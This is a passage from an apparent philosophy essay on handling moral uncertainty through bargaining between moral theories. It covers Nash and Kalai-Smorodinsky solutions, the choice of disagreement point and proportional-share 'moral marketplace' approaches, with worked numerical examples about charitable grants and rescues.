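Dropping symmetry without adding another axiom would allow too many rules. For example, "my favourite theory" satisfies the other three axioms if the agent breaks its ties by consulting her other theories. It is scale-invariant because it uses only one theory's ranking at a time, and it satisfies IIA because the favourite theory's best option remains best when other options disappear. We can exclude it by requiring that every hypothesis gain something whenever they all can. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) reports that only the weighted products satisfy this requirement,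 scale invariance and IIA. But the exponents can be any positive numbers that sum to 1, and these axioms don't connect them to credences.

Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, supplied an argument that makes the connection. Suppose Abdullah's credence is 70% in the all-species theory and 30% in the humans-only theory. He can describe the same state of mind as ten hypotheses with a credence of 10% each, seven of them copies of the first theory and three of the second. All ten have equal credence, so Nash's original axioms apply, and the solution maximises the product of ten gains. Seven of these gains are always identical, and so are the other three, so the product is

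(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>)<sup>7</sup> × (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)<sup>3</sup>

Taking the tenth root does not change which point is best, and it turns the exponents into 0.7 and 0.3. The same steps work for any credences that are fractions, and fractions can approximate any other credence as closely as we like.

The argument arguably suits hypotheses better than people, because it is hard to see why one negotiator should count as seven, whereas a credence of 70% equals the total credence of seven hypotheses at 10% each. Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, also derived a weighted product, but by a different argument. Their bargainers do not know which of several types the other party is, and the exponent on each type's gain is the probability of that type, which is closely analogous to the credence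 in a hypothesis.

Kalai's argument relies on what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call clone independence, the principle that splitting a hypothesis into identical copies should change nothing. Among weights that rise with credence, only those proportional to credence satisfy it. Suppose an agent weighted hypotheses by the squares of her credences, and had credences of 60% and 40% in two hypotheses that favored opposed options. The weights would be 0.36 and 0.16, and the bargain would choose the first hypothesis's option with probability 69%. If she split the first hypothesis into two copies at 30% each, their weights would total 0.18, and the probability would fall to 53%.

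Clone independence covers only exact copies of a hypothesis, but real moral outlooks come in versions that differ slightly. Treutlein notes that the Nash solution varies continuously with the feasible set and the disagreement point. Replacing a hypothesis with several near-copies should therefore shift the advice only slightly, provided the near-copies do not make the disagreement point jump.

### Removing an option that nobody chose

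Nash defended IIA by imagining two people who agree on a fair bargain from a large set. They should be willing to agree in advance not to pursue certain other bargains, which would leave them with a smaller set and the same solution. Hypotheses cannot make such an agreement, but a similar argument applies to a single agent. If Abdullah would fund eradication when he could also fund the vegan campaigners' leaflets, it is hard to see why he should change his mind when the campaigners withdraw their application.

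Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested a reply in 1957. The best outcome a party could hope for may affect what counts as a fair deal, so removing that outcome could change the solution even if nobody expected to get it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think this reply has about as much merit for theories as for people. Hypotheses don't hope for anything, but we can restate the point in terms of available gains. On the all-species theory, eradication achieves only half of the largest possible gain while leaflets are available, and all of it once they are removed. Without a common unit, the range of available outcomes is one of the few signs of how much is at stake on each theory, and IIA requires the agent to ignore changes at the top of that range.

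Another well-known example is less damaging to IIA. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) cites Amartya Sen's case of a diner who leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. Adding an apple seems to reverse the diner's preference between taking the first apple and taking none. But taking the last apple is rude and taking one of two is not, so a theory on which manners matter can assign the two acts different utilities. IIA applies only when the remaining options keep their utilities.

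A more practical difficulty is that IIA holds the disagreement point fixed, whereas the agent may calculate that point from the options. The complete method can then violate IIA even though the product rule satisfies it. Suppose Abdullah uses the anti-utopia point of the Pareto frontier. When the campaigners withdraw, only cash transfers, eradication and the lotteries between them are left on the frontier. The lowest humans-only utility there rises from 0 to 9, so d moves from (10, 0) to (10, 9). The gains become (0, 1) for cash transfers and (5, 0) for eradication. These are two opposed options, so at equal credence the bargaining solution is to toss a coin between them, whereas before the withdrawal it was to fund eradication for certain.

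### Options that nobody should choose

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are willing to leave IIA open, but they find compelling the weaker condition that adding or removing Pareto-dominated options should not change the solution. Luce and Raiffa's reply has little force against this condition, because a dominated option cannot raise the best outcome available on any hypothesis. Abdullah should choose among the three serious applications as he would if nobody had proposed injecting rats with random chemicals.

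Whether he does so depends once more on the disagreement point, because the rat research scores −50 on the all-species theory. The table shows the results at equal credence.

| Anti-utopia point taken over | Without the rat research | With the rat research |
|---|---|---|
| The Pareto frontier | d = (10, 0), fund eradication | d = (10, 0), fund eradication |
| All options | d = (10, 0), fund eradication | d = (−50, 0), fund cash transfers |

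In the last case, the gains are (60, 10) for cash transfers and (65, 9) for eradication, so the products are 600 and 585, and cash transfers win. On the all-species theory, eradication is still better than cash transfers by 5. When d is at 10, choosing eradication raises that theory's gain from 0 to 5, but when d is at −50, it raises the gain from 60 to 65, only 8%. The humans-only theory loses a tenth of its gain in both cases. The existence of an option that is terrible for animals therefore moves the money away from the grant that helps them.

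The size of the effect depends on how bad the research is. If the research is worth −30 or higher on the all-species theory, Abdullah should still fund eradication. Between −30 and −40 he should use a lottery, and at −40 or lower he should give all the money to cash transfers. An agent could therefore change her decision just by thinking of a worse experiment and adding it to the list.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a reason to calculate the anti-utopia point using only the frontier, but they do not claim it as an advantage over MEC. Versions of MEC that put theories on one scale by equalising the spread of their utilities have the same problem, and measuring the spread along the frontier solves it in the same way.

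### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

An agent who takes Luce and Raiffa's reply seriously needs a different rule. The best-known candidate comes from Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. The agent first finds the largest gain that each hypothesis could get without any hypothesis falling below d. The point that combines these largest gains is the ideal point, and it is usually not feasible. She then draws a straight line from d to the ideal point and selects the feasible point furthest along it. With two hypotheses, and m<sub>i</sub> as the highest utility on hypothesis i, the solution is the point on the Pareto frontier where

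(u<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>) / (m<sub>1</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>) = (u<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>) / (m<sub>2</sub> − d<sub>2</sub>)

Every hypothesis thus gets the same fraction of its largest gain. Like the Nash solution, this solution does not depend on units, because changing a hypothesis's unit multiplies its gain and its largest gain by the same number.

With d at (10, 0), the largest gain in Abdullah's case is 10 on both theories, so the solution has to give them equal gains. A lottery that funds leaflets with probability t and eradication otherwise gives gains of 5 + 5t on the all-species theory and 9 − 9t on the humans-only theory, which are equal when t is 2/7. At equal credence, Abdullah should therefore fund eradication with probability 71% and leaflets with probability 29%, which gives each theory 64% of its largest gain. The Nash solution is to fund eradication for certain,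 which gives the all-species theory 50% of its largest gain and the humans-only theory 90%.

If the campaigners withdraw and d stays at (10, 0), the largest gain on the all-species theory falls to 5. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution then becomes a lottery with 91% on eradication and 9% on cash transfers. The 29% that had gone to leaflets does not simply pass to eradication, because the solution gives each theory the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and that gain is now smaller for the all-species theory.

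In place of IIA, this solution satisfies an axiom called monotonicity. Suppose new options enlarge the feasible set without changing the largest possible gain for any party except perhaps one. Monotonicity requires that this party not end up with less than before. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that among two-party rules that satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, only the Nash solution satisfies IIA and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity, so no rule can satisfy all five conditions.

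Suppose two hypotheses are equally credible, the disagreement point d is (0, 0), and the options are worth (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select the middle option. If an option worth (1, 0.7) is added, the largest possible gain on each hypothesis is still 1, so monotonicity requires that neither hypothesis end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this axiom because it moves to the new option, which lowers the second hypothesis's gain from 0.75 to 0.7. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both hypotheses about 0.77, but only through a lottery that selects (0, 1) with probability 23%.

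A person in the second hypothesis's position might reasonably object to losing out when the available options have improved, but the objection seems weaker when nobody is in that position. The new option is the best available on the first hypothesis and nearly as good as the old compromise on the second. For an agent that wants to choose well, it seems odd to reject that option for a lottery with a 23% chance of the worst result on the first hypothesis. Monotonicity seems to express fairness between persons, and the case for bargaining between hypotheses cannot rest on such fairness.

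The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution also becomes more complicated with three or more hypotheses. Suppose two of them favour opposite options, and a third gets its largest gain from either. If all three must receive the same fraction of their largest possible gains, the first two can get at most half each, so the third also gets only half, although it could get its full gain without reducing theirs. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) fixes this by raising the lowest fraction as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. In the example, the first two hypotheses still get half each, and the third gets its full gain.

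A more serious problem is that the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores credences, so a hypothesis at 1% counts as much as one at 99%. Treutlein raises a related objection about people. If two parties have identical aims and a third has different ones, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution splits a fixed surplus evenly between the pair's aims and the third party's, whereas the Nash solution gives the pair's aims two thirds. Making each hypothesis's fraction proportional to its credence would take credences into account, but it would violate clone independence. With two opposed options and credences of 60% and 40%, this modified rule chooses the first option with probability 60%. If the agent splits the first hypothesis into two copies at 30% each, the fractions must be in the ratio 30 to 40, and the probability drops to 43%. For uncertainty about values, this is a stronger reason to prefer the Nash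 product than any argument about monotonicity.

The product can also be derived without IIA, using an axiom by the economist Terje Lensberg that Treutlein finds very appealing. Suppose several parties have reached a solution, and some of them keep exactly what they have while the others bargain again over what is left. Lensberg's axiom requires the second bargain to give the same result as the first. Together with Pareto optimality, scale invariance and equal treatment of the parties, it singles out the unweighted Nash solution. The weighted product also satisfies the axiom, since the fixed gains only multiply every product by a constant. An agent with many hypotheses could therefore settle the conflict between two of them, holding the gains of the rest at the solution, without changing the overall result. Treutlein is unsure whether the axiom also singles out the weighted family.

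### Bargaining without a single ranking

The four axioms determine which point to select from each feasible set. They do not require the selected points to be best under an overall ranking of lotteries, and Peitler and Schlag show that no ranking that satisfies the vNM axioms could make them so.

Their argument uses an arbitrator who ranks every option and lottery and then chooses the highest-ranked one. Take two opposed options worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the disagreement point d at (0, 0). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both select (0.5, 0.5), a fair coin toss between the two options, so the arbitrator must rank the toss strictly above each option. By the vNM axiom of independence, the toss can be better than the first option only if the second is better than the first, and better than the second only if the first is better than the second. These conditions cannot both hold.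 Peitler and Schlag point out that economists have long known this, and that the same argument applies to any rule that requires treating the parties equally before the coin lands.

This is compatible with the Nash solution always maximising some weighted sum of utilities, even though a weighted sum satisfies the vNM axioms. The two options tie on that sum, as leaflets and eradication did in Abdullah's lottery, so the coin toss scores the same as either option.

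Peitler and Schlag think that an arbitrator should have a rational ranking, so they propose a replacement called menu-contingent utilitarianism. It sets each party's utility to 0 at the disagreement point and to 1 at their best outcome that leaves nobody below that point, then adds the utilities. Like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it lets an unchosen option affect the result, but their axioms limit when this can happen. Removing an option can change the ranking of the others only if, for at least one party, no lottery over the remaining options is exactly as good as the removed one, which means that the option was strictly the best or worst for that party. This is a precise version of Luce and Raiffa's suggestion.

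Their rule treats all parties equally, but an agent could multiply each theory's term by her credence in that theory. If Abdullah did this with 70% credence in the all-species theory, leaflets would score 0.7, eradication 0.62 and cash transfers 0.3. He would fund leaflets for certain, whereas the Nash solution recommends a lottery that gives leaflets a 40% chance. He would switch from eradication to leaflets when his credence in the all-species theory reached about 64%. The weighted rule is in effect a form of MEC with a formula for setting the units, and like MEC it doesn't need randomisation.

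### A geometric average behind a veil of ignorance

Garrabrant (2022), in the essay series *Geometric Rationality*, interprets the weighted product as a weighted geometric average of the gains, without starting from axioms. The product is an average because credences sum to 1. For Abdullah's lottery at 70% credence, the gains are 7 and 5.4, and the product, 6.48, lies between them.

Garrabrant places this geometric average behind a veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose without knowing who they will turn out to be. A utilitarian behind the veil maximises the ordinary average of everyone's expected utility, while an egalitarian maximises the utility of whoever does worst. Unlike the geometric average, both rules require comparing one person's units of utility with another's. When each utility function is scaled so that its gain at the Nash solution is 1, the solution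 agrees with both the utilitarian's rule, which here is MEC, and the egalitarian's rule.

The rescaled figures from Nash's proof illustrate this at equal credence. Eradication is worth (1, 1), leaflets (2, 0) and cash transfers (0, 1.11). Their averages are 1, 1 and 0.56, so no application beats eradication on the utilitarian test. Their lowest values are 1, 0 and 0, so eradication wins on the egalitarian test. Both results hold whenever all the parties can gain, because in these units no feasible point has a weighted average above 1, so none can give every party more than 1.

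The veil is more natural for hypotheses than for people. Garrabrant admits that it is unclear what probability someone behind the veil should assign to being each person. An agent who is uncertain about values really doesn't know which hypothesis is right, and her credences are the probabilities she needs. The veil therefore explains why credences belong in the exponents, which Nash's symmetry axiom could not do.

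It gives less reason to choose a geometric average over an ordinary one. Scale invariance is one reason, but it is already among Nash's axioms. Garrabrant also points to Kelly betting, a rule for gamblers that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. A Kelly gambler who must divide all her money between two exclusive outcomes bets on each in proportion to its probability, just as the Nash solution divides a lottery between two opposed options in proportion to credence. But the gambler has a reason to use logarithms, because her winnings from one bet become her stake in the next and the rule makes her wealth grow fastest in the long run. Nothing compounds in this way when Abdullah awards a single grant.

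## Choosing the disagreement point

Nash's axioms determine which point the agent selects once she has a disagreement point d, but they don't determine where to put d. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack each keep their own belongings if they fail to agree on a swap. Hypotheses have no such fallback, because only the agent acts.

The choice of disagreement point affects which hypotheses the bargain favours. If the agent raises one hypothesis's disagreement utility and changes nothing else, that hypothesis's gain from any given option shrinks. Its implied weight, p<sub>i</sub>/(u<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>), therefore grows, and the solution moves in its favour or stays where it is.

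### Results or rationale

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt would judge each candidate for the disagreement point d by the advice it produces. In their 2024 article, as quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they also ask that the point be "reasonably simple and elegant". Without this requirement, an agent could move d in every new case to get almost any answer she wanted.

Lloyd resists this approach and wants the disagreement point d to follow from the idea behind the model. His model treats moral theories as property owners. Without a deal, each theory uses what it owns, so we can find d without looking at the theories' verdicts. When the agent faces a choice that she cannot divide, each theory owns a chance of making the decision, equal to her credence in that theory.

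Lloyd has a point. If Abdullah asks why he should fund eradication, it doesn't help much to tell him that someone chose d because it leads to answers like this one. But Lloyd's own model also relies on verdicts to some extent. He starts from the intuition that a donor should divide her money in proportion to her credences, and recommends the property model partly because it gives that result. Someone who doesn't share the intuition may see no reason to think of moral theories as owning anything.

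A more practical weakness of judging by results is that the clearest cases do not single out one point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that the diner might well do better to refrain from meat. With d at the anti-utopia point or the random dictator point, she should eat it with probability 60%. If d is doing nothing, meaning leaving the meat alone, she should refrain for certain, since any chance of eating it would put the strict hypothesis below d. But this would hold even if her credence in the strict hypothesis were 1%, so the point gives the attractive verdict for a bad reason. If d is what she would do with morality set aside, she should eat the meat for certain, because she slightly prefers the taste.

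Both kinds of argument can also apply to the same disagreement point. Treutlein studies agents who might cooperate with similar agents in distant parts of the universe without ever making contact, so no real negotiation can break down there either. He starts from the natural idea that without a compromise, each agent would pursue its own aims. He then doubts this fallback because of its results. In one of his three-party examples, any deal that leaves nobody worse off than the fallback gives two of the parties a reason to abandon the third and cooperate with each other.

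### The two anti-utopia points

The anti-utopia point over all options, d, gives each hypothesis the lowest utility it assigns to any option. The agent doesn't need to decide what counts as a default, and she never has to discard an option, because none falls below d for any hypothesis. Every hypothesis that distinguishes between the options also assigns at least one of them more utility than it receives at d.

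However, the worst option on one hypothesis is rarely the worst on another, so usually no option or lottery would produce this disagreement point, and it is not literally a fallback. It also depends on the worst options on the list, which is why adding a proposal to inject rats with random chemicals moved Abdullah's money from eradication to cash transfers.

Using each hypothesis's lowest utility on the Pareto frontier avoids that result. But the frontier excludes an option only if some other option is at least as good on every hypothesis in which the agent has any credence. Suppose Abdullah acquires 0.1% credence in a third hypothesis, on which only migraine research matters, and splits the rest equally between his original two. The rat research is now the best option on one hypothesis, so it joins the frontier, and the all-species component of d drops from 10 to −50.

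The solution gives the rat research a probability of 0.1%, which seems reasonable. But the other 99.9% moves from eradication to cash transfers, although the two grants are equally worthless under the new hypothesis, so a tiny credence in a hypothesis about migraines has changed the outcome of a disagreement about animals and people. For almost any option, an open-minded agent will have some credence in a hypothesis that favours it, and for her the two anti-utopia points will often be nearly the same.

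### The random dictator point

The random dictator point, which Greaves used in her talk, has a better claim to be a real fallback, because the agent could bring it about by holding the lottery. It also guarantees a hypothesis with credence p at least a fraction p of the distance from its worst available utility to its best, because the solution can't be worse than d on any hypothesis. Lloyd's principle leads to much the same point in choices that the agent can't divide, since owning a chance to decide amounts to holding a ticket in this lottery.

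This disagreement point depends only on each hypothesis's favourite option, so adding a terrible option normally doesn't affect it. But the point is undefined when a hypothesis has several favourites that other hypotheses value differently. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention this problem and set it aside. The problem could arise often, because many moral views forbid a few acts and are indifferent between the rest.

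Suppose an agent has promised to deliver a parcel. She has equal credence in a hypothesis on which only keeping the promise matters and one on which only the total benefit matters. She can deliver the parcel wastefully, worth (1, 0), deliver it efficiently, worth (1, 0.6), or break the promise and do something more useful, worth (0, 1). Both ways of delivering the parcel are equally good on the first hypothesis, so the definition does not determine which one she would choose if that hypothesis were dictator.

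- If it would choose efficient delivery, d is (0.5, 0.8), and the solution is to toss a fair coin between efficient delivery and breaking the promise.
- If it would choose wasteful delivery, d is (0.5, 0.5), and the solution is to deliver the parcel efficiently with probability 87.5%.

One fix is to rule out dominated options when breaking ties, which here leaves only efficient delivery. This isn't enough if a third hypothesis prefers the method that the second considers wasteful, because then neither method dominates the other. The agent could pick among tied options at random, but the odds would then depend on how finely she had listed them, such as whether she counted delivery by the red van and delivery by the blue van separately.

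Wasteful delivery works like a threat in this example, because the promise hypothesis gets more when its fallback is worse for its rival. In 1953 Nash proposed a disagreement point for people based on this idea, in which each bargainer chooses what to do if talks fail to get better terms. Treutlein gives a two-player game in which one player threatens an action that would leave her with 2 instead of 3 and her opponent with −3 instead of 3. The threatened player then settles for 2.5, less than the 3 he would have had if both had looked after their own interests. Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to such coercion. A single agent has even less reason to take threats into account, since the ability to do more damage to other moral views doesn't make a view more credible.

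### Fallbacks that do not depend on the options

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider fixing d from outside the bargaining problem, for instance at doing nothing or at whatever is best on non-moral grounds. Each of these is a definite outcome, so the agent can work out its utility under every hypothesis. Once she has identified the act, ties cause no trouble, and adding or removing other options doesn't change d. The complete method then satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which it can violate when the agent calculates d from the options.

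Doing nothing makes sense as the disagreement point for a grant-maker who can leave the money in the bank. It is less suitable when the theories disagree about whether to act at all. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless the agent pushes a man into its path. One theory recommends pushing him and the other forbids it. Doing nothing is the best option on the second theory, so it is on the Pareto frontier, and no alternative is at least as good on both theories. The solution is then to do nothing, whatever the agent's credences. Similarly, if any other point on the frontier is chosen as the disagreement point, the solution is that point.

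It may also be unclear what counts as doing nothing. Doing nothing means continuing to give for a donor with a standing order to a charity, but keeping the money for a donor without one. It is hard to see why a standing order should change what morality recommends.

The non-moral disagreement point comes closest to what the agent would do if her moral reflection produced no answer. But it lets her tastes influence the moral advice. Two people with the same credences and options could get different recommendations because one of them enjoys what a hypothesis favours, which gives that hypothesis a stronger bargaining position.

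Other fallbacks suit particular settings, such as proportional shares when the agent is dividing money, or a policy of continuing to learn when she expects more evidence about the right values.

### One problem, five disagreement points

Noor has inherited a disused church and has three proposals for it. She has 70% credence that only welfare matters and 30% that only cultural excellence matters. She could also leave the church empty, which would do nothing for anyone's welfare but preserve a fine interior that a shelter would ruin.

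| Option | Welfare (70%) | Excellence (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Homeless shelter | 10 | 0 |
| Music school for poor children | 7 | 6 |
| Concert hall | 2 | 10 |
| Leave it empty | 0 | 4 |

The three proposals are on the Pareto frontier, but leaving the church empty is not, since the school and the hall are both better than that under each hypothesis. Noor loves concerts, so on non-moral grounds she would build the hall. The welfare figure comes first in each pair in the next table.

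| Disagreement point | d | Solution | Resulting utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia, all options | (0, 0) | School | (7, 6) |
| Anti-utopia, Pareto frontier | (2, 0) | School 80%, shelter 20% | (7.6, 4.8) |
| Random dictator | (7.6, 3) | School 59%, shelter 41% | (8.23, 3.54) |
| Doing nothing | (0, 4) | School 93%, hall 7% | (6.65, 6.28) |
| Best on non-moral grounds | (2, 10) | Hall | (2, 10) |

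In the second row, for example, if Noor chooses the shelter with probability s and the school otherwise, the gains over d are 5 + 3s on welfare and 6 − 6s on excellence. The weighted product of these gains is largest at s = 0.2.

Moving from the first row to the second raises only the welfare component of d, from 0 to 2, and the solution shifts towards the shelter. Using the outcome of doing nothing as d instead raises only the excellence component, from 0 to 4, and the solution shifts slightly towards the hall. In the last row, the excellence hypothesis already has its best outcome at d, so nothing remains to bargain over, and Noor builds the hall despite her 70% credence that only welfare matters.

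The random dictator point is the most favourable to welfare because credence enters the calculation twice, in the exponents and in d. If credence in welfare were 30% instead of 70%, this point would favour excellence in the same way, giving the hall a probability of 44%, compared with 25% under the frontier version of anti-utopia.

The random dictator point also leaves less room for a definite compromise. With d at the frontier's anti-utopia point, Noor should choose the school for certain at any credence in welfare from 40% to 62.5%. With the random dictator point, the range is only about 49% to 53%, and outside it she should use a lottery. An agent who chose bargaining in the hope of compromises may see this as a serious drawback, even if the fallback is more realistic. At equal credence, though, Noor should choose the school under both anti-utopia points and the random dictator point,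 so the choice between them matters most when her credences are lopsided.

### Attitudes to risk

Lloyd's main numerical objection concerns a donor, J, who is deciding what percentage h of her money to give to global health, with the rest going to help future generations. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, with utilities of h/100 and 1 − h/100, she gives 60% to global health under both the anti-utopia and random dictator points.

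Now suppose that the health theory is risk-averse, with utility √(h/100), while the other theory remains risk-neutral. The random dictator point is (0.6, 0.4), because J would give everything to global health with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. On the health theory, a guaranteed donation of 36% is as good as this lottery, since √0.36 = 0.6. The other theory is no worse off than at d as long as h is at most 60. The bargaining range is therefore 36% to 60%, and the solution is very close to 50%.

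Lloyd says that the anti-utopia point also gives one half, and cites Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's theorem about two options. But that theorem covers only two pure options and the lotteries between them, whereas J can divide her money in any proportion. With d at (0, 0), she has to maximise

(√(h/100))<sup>0.6</sup> × (1 − h/100)<sup>0.4</sup>

The first factor equals (h/100)<sup>0.3</sup>, so the square root has the same effect as halving the exponent. The solution gives global health 0.3/(0.3 + 0.4) = 3/7 of the money, or about 43%. The correction strengthens Lloyd's objection, since 43% is further from the 60% he considers appropriate.

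The same calculation works for other combinations, with a square root in the utility of each risk-averse theory.

| Risk-averse theory | Global health's share, random dictator | Global health's share, anti-utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| Health theory only | 50% | 43% |
| Future theory only | 75% | 75% |
| Both | 65% | 60% |

Being the only risk-averse party is a disadvantage under both points, but for somewhat different reasons. Under the random dictator point, the risk-averse theory has a poor fallback, because the lottery is worth no more to it than a guaranteed share much smaller than its proportional one. The anti-utopia point involves no lottery, but the health theory's square-root utility flattens as the donation grows. Doubling the donation to global health raises that theory's gain by only 41%, so extra money for global health counts for less in the Nash product.

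Whether this is an objection depends on what the square root represents, which the method cannot take into account. If the first donations to global health do much more good than later ones, J has a sound reason to send some of the later money elsewhere. If every dollar does the same amount of good and the curve reflects only how the theory ranks gambles, Lloyd's complaint about vNM functions applies.

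The problem seems to come from the utilities more than from either disagreement point. MEC has the same problem if J uses these vNM functions and scales both from 0 to 1. She would then give global health 100% if both theories were risk-neutral, but only 56% if the health theory were risk-averse, which is a larger drop than the bargain produces. A fallback of proportional shares would keep her at 60% in this example, but only because that division is already on the Pareto frontier, so there is nothing to bargain over. When the theories have something to trade, their attitudes to risk can again affect the terms.

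## Giving each hypothesis a share of the resources

Kaczmarek and colleagues base a whole theory, the Moral Marketplace Theory, on proportional shares. They imagine that each moral theory has a representative, who owns a share of the agent's resources equal to the agent's credence in that theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like, and they may make contracts with each other, but only if every party gains. The agent then carries out the combined result of this spending and these contracts.

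### The intuition about splitting

Jane intends to give away her fortune. On one theory she finds credible, she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, and on another she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should split the money in proportion to her credences. Their general principle, Proportionality, is that an agent with x% credence in a theory should use x% of her resources as that theory recommends.

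Some large donors seem to agree. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna promised to give away billions of dollars. Open Philanthropy, which carried out their plans, described a policy of "worldview diversification", under which it allocates some money to each of several outlooks. These outlooks combine moral views with factual ones, so the policy is only a loose precedent.

Jane's case is also easy for the principle, because soup kitchens neither help nor hinder deworming and the donation is high-stakes on both theories compared with the other choices she will face. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out both features.

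The intuition might be just a habit. Lloyd mentions research showing that retirement savers offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their money in bonds, while similar savers offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths in stocks. That looks irrational, and a donor who splits her money between theories may be doing the same thing. Lloyd replies that his intuition about donations survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about splitting investments, but this won't persuade a reader who doesn't share his intuition about donations.

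### Why MEC almost never recommends a proportional split

Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the deworming theory, on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens. She has 40% credence in the other theory, on which the ratio is reversed. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the donation is worth 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the first theory and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the second. Assuming a common unit, its expected choiceworthiness is

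0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises up to d = 100, so under MEC Jane should give everything to deworming. That scores 340, against 308 for the proportional split. With credence p in the deworming theory, the slope is 8p − 4, so deworming gets everything at a credence of 51% and nothing at 49%. At 50%, every split scores the same.

MEC can recommend a split if each extra dollar does less good than the one before. But the split matches Jane's credences only if the returns diminish at a particular rate. If the value of a donation on each theory is the logarithm of the amount given to its favoured charity, and the theories share a unit, then MEC gives deworming exactly 60%. If the value is the square root of that amount, deworming gets 69%.

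Diminishing returns can also justify splitting resources without any moral uncertainty. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, separates this reason for splitting from moral uncertainty. A utilitarian who is certain of her view might fund the best opportunities in one field and then move to another, but diminishing returns don't explain why doubt about utilitarianism should lead anyone to divide her money.

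### Contracts between owners

The Moral Marketplace Theory builds directly on Plant's essay. Plant divides the agent into "sub-agents", gives them money and time in proportion to credence, and asks what they would agree to in a "moral marketplace". He relies on everyday intuitions about bargaining instead of a formula. The later theory adds the Nash solution, with the proportional division as the disagreement point.

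In Jane's first case, the representatives have nothing to trade, so one spends her 60% on deworming and the other spends her 40% on soup kitchens. The marketplace theory gives a more definite answer here than a Nash bargain from the random dictator point. If both moral theories value donations linearly, a 60–40 split is no better under that bargain than staking the whole fortune on a lottery with 60–40 odds, though Lloyd isn't sure that this indifference is a fault. Under the marketplace theory, neither representative gains by swapping her share for a ticket in such a lottery, so they keep the split.

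Contracts matter when the representatives would otherwise work against each other. In a case called Procreation, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism. Total utilitarianism implies that she should fund a fertility programme, while anti-natalism implies that creating people is gravely wrong and that she should fund contraception. If each representative spends half the money on the programme her theory favours, the two programmes cancel out. Bed nets that protect children from malaria have some value under both theories.

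Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these values:

- Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

With f and c both at one half, each theory gets 0, so the gains are the same as the values. Their product simplifies to

9m² − 100(f − c)²

The first term is largest when all the money goes to nets, and the second can only reduce the total, so the solution is m = 1, which gives each theory 3. Neither representative would fund nets without a contract that binds both, because a dollar for her favourite programme is worth more to her than a dollar for nets, whatever the other does.

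Plant doubts that such a deal would hold if the shares were very unequal. He suggests that if one side has £1,000 and the other £1, the richer side may prefer to fund its own programme and put up with a little opposition. He is right about a deal that puts all the money into the compromise, but each side could instead move just £1 to it. With the values above, both sides would gain, because those two pounds had been cancelling out. The table shows the Nash solution for Procreation as Jane's credence in total utilitarianism rises.

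| Credence in total utilitarianism | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fertility 50%, contraception 50% | Nets 100% |
| 60% | Fertility 60%, contraception 40% | Fertility 12%, nets 88% |
| 75% | Fertility 75%, contraception 25% | Fertility 45%, nets 55% |
| 90% | Fertility 90%, contraception 10% | Fertility 78%, nets 22% |

None of these contracts funds contraception, although the anti-natalist representative owns as much as half the money. She does better by giving up her contraception programme in return for a cut in the fertility budget.

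These figures use the unweighted product, as Kaczmarek and colleagues do. They call the difference from the weighted version unimportant for their purposes, but it affects the terms of the contract. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and then lists it as two identical theories at 30% each. The two representatives together still own 60% of the money, so the disagreement point stays the same. But the utilitarian gain now appears twice in the product, and fertility's share rises from 12% to 21%. With the credences as exponents, the share is 17% either way. Leaving out the exponents therefore violates clone independence, though one could defend it because credence already determines who owns what and shouldn't count again.

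### Lottery tickets for indivisible choices

Many moral choices don't involve dividing anything. Sometimes an agent could divide her resources but would be foolish to do so, as in a case called Mining Safari. Ten giraffes are trapped in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries in another. A rescuer can block one shaft with bricks, which saves the animals in it and drowns the others. If she blocks neither, some of each survive. If she divides the bricks between the shafts, debris washes in and all the animals die.

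She has equal credence in two views, named after the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. On Singer's view a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and on Kagan's it counts a quarter as much.

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Read literally, Proportionality would require the rescuer to put half the bricks in each shaft, which is the worst option on both views. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore treat the case as a choice between four separate options. Each representative gets a lottery ticket instead of a share of the bricks, and her chance of winning equals the credence in her theory. The winner decides what the rescuer does. The representatives can make contracts before the draw.

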